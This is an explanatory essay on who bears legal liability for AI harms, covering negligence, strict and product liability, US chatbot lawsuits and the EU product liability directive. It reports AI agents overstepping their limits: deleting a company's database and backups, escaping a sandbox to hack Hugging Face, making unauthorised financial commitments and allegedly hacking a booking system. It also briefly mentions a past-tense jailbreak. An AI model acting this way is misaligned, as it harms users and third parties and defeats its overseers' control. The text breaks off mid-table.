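# Who should be liable for AI harms: developers, deployers or users

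## The parties, the harms and how liability rules change behaviour

Liability rules for AI harms decide who pays when an AI system injures someone, damages property or causes a financial loss. Most of these rules belong to tort law, the part of civil law that lets a victim recover money from whoever is responsible for an injury, even without a contract between them. An AI system owns nothing and is not a legal person, so a court can only move the loss to a human or a company, or leave it with the victim. Those who might be liable are the developer that trained the model, the deployer that put it to use and the user who gave it instructions. The choice among them determines whether the victim is compensated, and it lets each company know in advance which accidents it will have to pay for and so which ones it should spend money to prevent.

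### Four parties and four kinds of harm

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the data in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to the founder, Jer Crane, in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume to get past it, according to Crane's account in TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Customers then arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild reservations from payment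 histories, calendars and emails, as CX Today's *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* describes.

In this case, Anthropic is the developer, the company that trains a general-purpose AI model and controls its design. The firm behind Cursor is the deployer, the business that builds the model into a service or runs it for its own purposes. PocketOS, which gave the agent its task, is the user. The rental businesses are third parties, victims who neither bought nor used the AI system. They had bought booking software and had no say in how PocketOS maintained it. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also the deployer. Victims might also blame someone outside these four roles. Crane's sharpest criticism went to Railway, the cloud host.

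The harm can take four forms, and the first is harm to the user. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging harms that included wrongful death and mental distress, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Users can also lose money. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

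The rental businesses were third parties, harmed by a loss of bookings that nobody intended. In a smaller case in Australia, a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. Yao also describes a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to act and to blog, and reportedly did not review the post.

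Users also harm third parties by deliberately misusing AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the documented cases. Misuse can be hard to distinguish from malfunction. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* (2026), a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that her former partner stalked and harassed her, that months of using ChatGPT had deepened his paranoid beliefs, and that the company failed to act on repeated warnings about him. If her allegations are true, the system helped to make him dangerous, although he did the stalking and harassment himself.

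The last form is harm by a developer's own internal agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). They had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. No customer had bought anything and no outsider had given the instruction, so OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user.

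Two lawsuits followed. In September, a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under California's computer crime law, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit". In November, California's attorney general asked a court to treat the company's practices as a public nuisance and make it give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither plaintiff is the company that the agents hacked, so neither case is an ordinary tort claim, in which a victim sues for its own losses.

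### What a victim has to prove

An ordinary negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies them to the users of AI agents under UK law. The leading UK case, *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), requires people to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to their "neighbours", meaning those whom their conduct closely affects.

Suppose one of the rental businesses sued everyone involved. It would first have to show that each defendant owed a duty of care to the customers of a customer. It would then have to show breach, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by letting an agent delete live data without asking anyone. To prove causation, it would have to show that the loss would not have happened without the breach and that a sensible person would have foreseen that kind of result. Lawyers call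 this second requirement proximate cause. Damage could also be hard to establish, because American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial loss, such as a missing booking.

Foreseeability is often an obstacle to claims against users. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write the text and send it, so *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests the user may be liable if the email is defamatory. It is much harder to foresee that an agent with a login problem will delete a database. California has removed one defence that relies on this gap. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Yao points out that the statute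 doesn't specify how a court should divide responsibility among the remaining parties.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Shavell (2005), a Harvard professor of law and economics, describes it as the dominant rule for accidents in his survey of the economic theory, *Liability for Accidents*. A defendant who took reasonable care owes nothing under this rule, however bad the accident.

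Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The claimant must still prove causation and damage, but not breach. Strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities. For example, a firm that blasts rock with explosives must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it set the charge perfectly, but the neighbour has to show that the blast caused the crack.

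Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products. Plaintiffs can sue in negligence or strict liability, and often do both. The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), for example, pleads negligence as well as strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. Even under strict liability, the victim must prove that the product was defective, and some tests for defective design are close to a test of whether the maker was careless.

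### Care, activity and the cost of accidents

Economists judge these rules by what they lead people to do before anything goes wrong. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi opened this line of work in 1970 with the idea of the least-cost avoider, the party who can prevent an accident most cheaply and on whom, the argument runs, the loss should therefore fall. Shavell's survey puts the theory in mathematical form. Let x be what an injurer spends on care, H the harm if an accident happens, and p(x) the probability of the accident, which falls as x rises, though by less with each extra dollar. The total cost to society is

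x + p(x)H.

Spending more on care is worthwhile as long as another dollar reduces expected harm by more than a dollar. The total of spending on care and expected harm is lowest at the level of care x₀ where that reduction equals one dollar, that is, where −p′(x₀)H = 1.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for its own care and also pays H whenever an accident occurs. Its expected bill is x + p(x)H, which equals the expected cost to society, so it chooses x₀ in its own interest. Under negligence, suppose the court sets the standard of reasonable care at x₀. An injurer that spends less must pay for accidents, and its expected bill is at least x₀ + p(x₀)H. An injurer that spends x₀ pays only that amount, and spending more gains it nothing. It therefore chooses x₀ again. Both rules produce efficient care, a result that Shavell credits to a 1973 paper by Brown.

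The equivalence depends on what courts can know. Under strict liability a court only has to observe the harm, but under negligence it must also work out x₀, which requires knowing how p responds to care, and find out what the injurer did. The legal standard cannot include precautions that the court cannot observe, so a self-interested injurer will skimp on them. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, the counterpart might be how seriously its staff followed up a strange result in an internal test.

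Strict liability and negligence differ more when the injurer also chooses how much of an activity to do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) separates the level of care, such as how carefully someone drives, from the level of activity, such as how many miles they drive. Let z be the number of times the injurer engages in the activity and b(z) the benefit it gets. The socially best level of activity is where the benefit of one more round equals its full cost, b′(z) = x₀ + p(x₀)H. The second term is the expected harm that remains even when everyone is careful. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for that harm and stops at the right point. Under negligence, a careful injurer doesn't pay for it and so continues until b′(z) = x₀, which is too much activity. The excess matters more when p(x₀)H is larger. Courts could in principle treat excessive activity as negligence, but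 they would then have to decide, for example, how many miles a person should drive.

For AI, the activity level is roughly the number of businesses that run an agent, the number of tasks they hand over and the reach they give it. Under negligence, a developer that had met every standard of care could license its model to another thousand companies without taking into account the accidents that care does not prevent. Hawthorne raises this worry in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, where he asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

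The analysis so far has assumed that only the injurer can reduce the risk. Victims often can too; a rental business, for example, could keep its own copy of its bookings. If the injurer always pays in full, the victim has no financial reason to take precautions. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. In the model, this leads both sides to take efficient care. A negligence rule does too, because a victim who expects the injurer to be careful also expects to bear any remaining loss. Efficient activity levels are harder to achieve, because whichever party does not bear the remaining loss will do too much. Shavell shows that no liability rule based on care alone gets both activity levels right, so the better choice depends on whose activity matters more. Making the injurer pay the state while the victim bears its own loss would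 solve the problem, but it would leave victims without compensation.

With AI, the two parties who can take precautions are often both on the side that causes the harm. Suppose a developer licenses a model to a deployer, whose agent has a 4% chance each year of doing $100m of damage to an outside company. The developer can cut that risk by 2 percentage points by spending $1.2m a year on alignment, which means making the model itself act as intended and without harming others, as distinct from adding filters around it. The deployer can cut it by 1 point by spending $0.6m a year on monitoring the agent. These figures are invented, but the $100m is at least within the range that companies now argue about. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, the chief executive of Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100m worth of computing power after the break-in there,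 though that was a demand and not a measured loss.

| Precautions | Cost of care | Yearly chance of harm | Expected harm | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 4% | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| Alignment only | $1.2m | 2% | $2.0m | $3.2m |
| Monitoring only | $0.6m | 3% | $3.0m | $3.6m |
| Both | $1.8m | 1% | $1.0m | $2.8m |

Total cost is lowest when both companies take care. Calabresi's search for a single least-cost avoider does not help here, because it assumes that one party's precautions are enough to prevent the accident, and neither company's are. Each precaution costs $0.6m per percentage point of risk removed. The example assumes that each works equally well with or without the other, but in practice a safer model would probably leave less for monitoring to catch. Even with both precautions in place, $1.0m a year of expected harm remains. Whether both companies take care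 depends on who has to pay the $100m.

### Why general-purpose models strain these rules

The *International AI Safety Report*, produced with the help of over 100 experts, makes no policy recommendations but treats it as uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with AI harms. Bengio and colleagues say this is mainly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread over several actors. They add that agents working with less human oversight increase the uncertainty. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, in a commentary also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, contrast the report's caution with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's suggestion that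 existing law can address most AI harms. They think the legal framework may exist but the facts are harder to prove.

Harm from AI is hard to predict partly because the models have so many uses. A maker of brakes knows what they are for, but the same few AI models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no testing before release can anticipate every way these models will fail. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In the economic model, p(x) is the probability of harm at a given level of care. Nobody knows it with much confidence for AI, and a court needs it to say what reasonable care would have been.

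Agents can also cause harm through learned behaviour. No engineer at Anthropic or Cursor wrote an instruction to delete a customer's database when a login fails. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that tort law has coped with AI by relying on the user's control over the output or on the developer's ability to foresee how people will use it, and that agents weaken both. Yao discusses a reply from the legal scholar Anat Lior, that courts can ask about foreseeability at a more general level, since alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when the particular failure is not. That seems right about the developer's duty, especially after a year of such incidents. Yao accepts the point but objects that it does not show how to divide fault between a developer and a user who could both have foreseen some kind of trouble.

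The evidence is also opaque, partly for technical reasons and partly because developers hold much of it. Researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Developers know what went wrong in training and internal tests, but much of that never becomes public. Hugging Face also demanded every execution trace from the agents that broke in, and OpenAI had not agreed when the demand became public. Lior told Axios that courts can find fault without opening the black box, just as they could infer it from the fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. The inference is weaker where two or three companies shaped the behaviour, because it shows that something was wrong but not which company was responsible. Liability can also reduce the available evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes companies hiding the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating proof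 of negligence, and finds evidence of this in cyber insurance.

Finally, several parties can be involved in the same system. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic could say that Cursor should have required confirmation before any destructive action, Cursor could blame the model, and both could ask why Railway let one call erase the backups along with the data. Open models, which anyone can download and alter, can add more parties. Axios describes a hypothetical business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud provider's machines and harms another company, but leaves open which of them should pay.

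## Deciding whether an AI model is a product

Before dividing a loss among a developer, a deployer and a cloud host, a court must decide which rules apply to each. In the United States, that depends heavily on whether the thing that caused the harm is a product. The maker of a defective product can be strictly liable. Someone who provides a service, such as an accountant or a doctor, is normally liable only for negligence. The same is true of someone who supplies information or ideas, if they are liable at all.

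Whether an AI model counts as a product also affects who can sue. In the nineteenth century, a manufacturer was generally liable only to people it had contracted with. American courts dropped that limit for negligence early in the twentieth century and left it out of the strict product liability they developed in the 1960s. A pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes can therefore sue a manufacturer she has never dealt with. If AI models are products, a third party injured by one could sue its developer in the same way.

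A presentation from George Mason University (2026) gives another reason why companies resist the product label. The label brings in a developed body of rules that some would call "highly punitive", and courts have awarded punitive damages in some product cases. But a victim can still win if the court rejects the label. In K.G.M., a California suit against social media companies, the judge decided that social media platforms are not products, so the jury never considered the product claims. The plaintiffs won on negligence, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts.

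### Devices and information

Most American states start from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. It makes a commercial seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the seller took all possible care and had no contract with the victim. Section 402A gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third)*, from 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough.

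A model isn't tangible, so a plaintiff has to rely on the analogy to tangible products. The analogy is fairly good in some respects, since a developer settles on a design, distributes it commercially to millions of people, and knows far more about its dangers than they do. But a chatbot composes a different answer for each user, which looks more like advice than a manufactured good. Google took this position in May 2026 in its motion to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that the dynamic outputs of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

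Courts have long distinguished defective devices from harmful information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose what to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because the ideas in a book are not a product, although its paper and binding are. The court contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product.

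An AI system can fall on either side of the line. A chatbot that tells someone which mushrooms are safe resembles the encyclopedia. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database resembles a machine that malfunctioned, since its words misled nobody. Even so, the rental businesses' purely financial loss would be an obstacle to a product liability claim, because section 402A covers only physical harm to people and property. Most cases that have reached American courts so far are about chatbots, which are the hardest to classify.

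### What the court decided in *Garcia*

The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, began using Character A.I., an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. The complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that within a couple of months he became addicted, mainly to chatbots playing figures from *Game of Thrones*, and that he withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the chatbots. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge must treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true.

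The defendants argued that the app was a service. Section 402A does not define "product", so the judge looked at how Florida's courts had extended strict liability. They had applied it to companies that lease goods rather than sell them, and had allowed claims by injured bystanders. She accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas, images or words as products. But she followed *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida court allowed a product claim by a person struck by a Lyft driver. He alleged that the design of the Lyft app had distracted the driver, so his claim concerned the app rather than any idea it conveyed.

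Garcia's complaint covered both content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and design. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She concluded that "Character A.I. is a product for the purposes of Plaintiff's product liability claims", provided that the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

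Lawyers have read this ruling differently. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question of whether the chatbot was a product "remained open" while the claims went ahead. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* describes a finding, limited to design defects, that the app is a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* has the broadest title but quotes the same limit.

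The text of the ruling supports Winston & Strawn's reading. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reviewed the law on the product question and stated a conclusion. The judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to decide "at this stage" whether the chatbot's output was speech, but she used no such words about whether it was a product. A court that only wants to let a claim proceed can do so in a line. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), on Rulings.law, a California judge held that the plaintiffs' allegation that the Uber app was a product was enough for the time being, and left the evidence for later.

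The holding is still narrow. It is one trial judge's view of Florida law, which other judges need not follow, and a jury would still have had to find that the app was defective. It covers an app, not language models in general. It also depends on a distinction between design and content that is hard to maintain for a chatbot. The judge counted the characters' human mannerisms as design, including stutters and sounds like "Uhm", although users see these only as words on a screen. Unlike an encyclopedia's errors, which come from its author, a chatbot's words come from how its maker trained and configured it. On this reasoning, a plaintiff who objects to what a chatbot wrote could often restate the complaint as an objection to its training.

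The order also matters for developers whose models other companies build on. Google had not made or distributed the app, but Garcia argued that it was liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product that became defective as a result. The judge said it would not be enough for Character Technologies merely to have used technology similar to what Google had made public. But the judge found that Garcia had alleged enough by also claiming that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing and chips.

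The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the wrong, which requires actual knowledge of it. Google employees had warned internally that users might read too much into a chatbot's words, and in 2021 Google had declined to release an earlier model, citing its safety policies. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the court could not yet consider evidence of what Google did to fix the problem after that decision. That's a fair point about proof. The case also shows an awkward incentive, because a developer's own safety research became the evidence that it knew of the wrong.

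No higher court reviewed any of this. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases.

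### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

The next ruling may come from California. On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered that an initial twelve suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco be coordinated in San Francisco Superior Court as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), JCCP 5431, and paused them until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The proceeding's name reflects these claims, not a finding that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

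The proceeding has added suits faster than it has progressed. At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expects will join the proceeding. One is on behalf of a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and the other two are by adults who allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis.

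By early December 2026, no reported ruling had settled whether ChatGPT is a product, either in the proceeding or in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit in the same court over a teenager's death. Trial judges in California have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. One judge treated Facebook as closer to a service. In 2023, a federal judge in the state examined each feature of several platforms separately and found that some were comparable to tangible property. The second approach would suit ChatGPT better, because a missing age check and bad medical advice raise different questions even when they come from the same system.

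A federal court might reach the issue sooner. *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who, according to the plaintiffs, killed his mother and then himself after long use of ChatGPT. His estate is suing in federal court over his death, while a state case concerns his mother's. In April, Judge Seeborg refused to halt the federal case in favour of the state one, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned which court should go first and did not address whether ChatGPT is a product. The plaintiffs in both cases plead strict liability and negligence, so two courts could consider the same chatbot's design, once with a user as the victim and once with a third party.

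State governments have mostly avoided the question of whether an AI model is a product. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. A state can sue a company for misleading consumers whether it sold them a product or a service.

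### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Even if a chatbot is a product, its maker has two further defences that the maker of a water heater lacks. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post, for example, generally has to sue whoever wrote it. Section 230 does not cover information that the service helped to create.

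A chatbot's reply has no obvious author other than the developer. A developer could argue that the user's prompt or the web pages in the training data supplied the content, but this argument looks weak where the model generated the sentences itself and stronger where a system quotes a page it has found. Plaintiffs can also avoid the question of authorship by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast, because the claim concerned the design of Snap's product rather than anything posted on it.

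The First Amendment defence is more serious. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But the defendants still had to show that the output was speech, and the judge thought they had relied too much on comparisons with video game characters and social media without explaining the similarities. She focused on whether the output expressed anything, drawing on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett of the US Supreme Court wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to a language model.

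FIRE, a free-speech organisation, criticises this as "only a cursory analysis" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some force, because the defence was about the rights of readers, who can take ideas from a text whoever or whatever wrote it. But a ruling that the output is speech would not end these suits. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that some speech has no constitutional protection, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. It is also not clear that such a ruling would protect the failure to check a child's age.

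A Florida federal court now has to consider whether an AI model is a product in a case with a third-party victim. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

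The two defences conflict. A developer relying on Section 230 wants the words to belong to someone else, but its First Amendment defence is stronger if they are its own expression. This is probably why the *Garcia* defendants relied on their users' rights instead. Plaintiffs who insist that the developer wrote the words weaken the Section 230 defence, but they also make the case look more like one about speech.

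A German court has accepted the first half of that argument and its consequences. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One had wrongly said that a publishing house ran subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The judges gave three reasons for denying Google the protection it has for ordinary search results, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*: the summaries are in their own words, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The judges also denied the statements free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced them, according to ASIS International, a security industry association.

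The court treated the summary as Google's own false statement and ordered the company to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. This was not a product liability case, so the publisher, which had suffered no physical injury, did not have to show a defect. Google has said it will appeal. For false statements about people and businesses, treating the output as the company's own statement is a simpler way to hold the company liable than product law, but it does little for someone injured by an agent's actions or by true information.

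### The European Union's answer

For injuries, EU Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a product liability directive from 1985, expressly defines software as a product. Its recitals, which explain how to read it, mention AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers. Software counts as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, so OpenAI's argument that it supplies a "software based service" would fail in the EU. But the recitals also state that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product, so a developer could still argue that its chatbot merely supplied bad information.

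The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without fault. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable in the same way if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. Components can be intangible, so a developer whose model runs inside another company's app can be liable alongside that company. The victim does not need the allegations of close involvement that Garcia needed against Google. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can sue a company that handles storage and shipping, and, as a last resort, distributors and some online marketplaces. The directive does not make a business liable if it only uses an AI system in its own work.

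Only natural persons can claim. They can recover for death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to psychological health), damage to property other than the defective product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for work are excluded. The parents in a case like *Garcia* would be covered, but PocketOS and the rental businesses would not, because they are companies and their data was used for work.

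A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by sending updates, courts must also consider the period until that control ends.

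The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order a defendant to disclose the evidence it holds, with limits to protect trade secrets. Article 10 provides several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
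| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

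The last row could matter most for AI. A claimant has to show that proving the defect or its link to the harm is excessively difficult, and that the defect or the link is likely, but does not have to explain how a neural network produced the harmful result. Courts will have to decide how much difficulty is excessive.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the defect came from software, updates or missing safety updates under its control. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the overall product or from the instructions it received. The development-risk defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. For a model under its developer's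 control, the relevant time extends beyond release. Developers might argue that some learned behaviours cannot be discovered in advance. Whether that argument succeeds depends, as with foreseeability in negligence, on how specific the knowledge must be, which the directive leaves to the courts. Member states may also exclude the development-risk defence, within limits.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and puts it on the market or into service, becomes its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in the risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A deployer that retrains a general model to give medical advice might meet this test, but one that only adds a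 company logo and a short instruction almost certainly would not. The person who made the change has a defence if the harm came from a part the change did not affect.

If both the developer and the deployer are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole amount from either. The one that pays may then seek a contribution from the other. A contract cannot exclude liability to the victim. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce that liability, but the victim's own fault can. Victims have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

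The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a business builds such software into a commercial product, the business is liable for any defect, not the volunteers who wrote the software. This partly answers the earlier question about an agent built on an open model. Charging a price or collecting personal data for other uses makes the supply commercial. It is less clear whether giving a model away to attract customers to paid services does too.

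The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026; older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace the country's product liability statute in December 2025. A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so if a country misses the deadline, a victim there cannot sue a developer under the directive itself, although the country's courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

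In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive as a companion law for cases that product liability leaves out. It would still have required fault but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. So if an AI agent destroys a company's business data, or a deployer that only uses AI in its own work harms someone, the victim still depends on national law and usually has to prove that someone was careless.

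## Choosing between negligence and strict liability

In the United States, too, victims usually have to prove carelessness when product liability does not apply. It may not apply when a developer's own agents cause harm before the company has sold or released the model, because product liability depends on commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Ramakrishnan defends negligence with some changes, but concedes that more scholars want to replace it with something stricter.

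### Who pays under each standard

Under negligence, the victim bears the loss if every company involved took reasonable care. But the duty of care is broad. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in Lawfare that a developer owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that the duty covers developing and storing a model as well as releasing it. A company that guarded a dangerous model so badly that criminals stole it could therefore be liable without having sold anything.

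Victims do not need a new statute to bring such a claim. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that tort law covers software unless a statute excludes it, and no general statute does. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, examines what these rules mean for developers when a model causes large-scale harm or someone uses it to cause such harm.

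Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm it causes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. On this view, the developer pays for harm caused by its model even if nobody can identify a precaution the developer failed to take.

The third candidate is vicarious liability, which comes from employment law. An employer must pay for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Applied to AI, a court would ask whether the system's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it. If so, whoever the system was working for would pay. For a released model, that could be the deployer or the user, because they give the agent its tasks, although some scholars would include the developer. When a developer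 runs agents for its own purposes, only the developer could be liable under this rule.

| Standard | Who pays | What the victim must prove, besides causation and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | A failure to take reasonable care |
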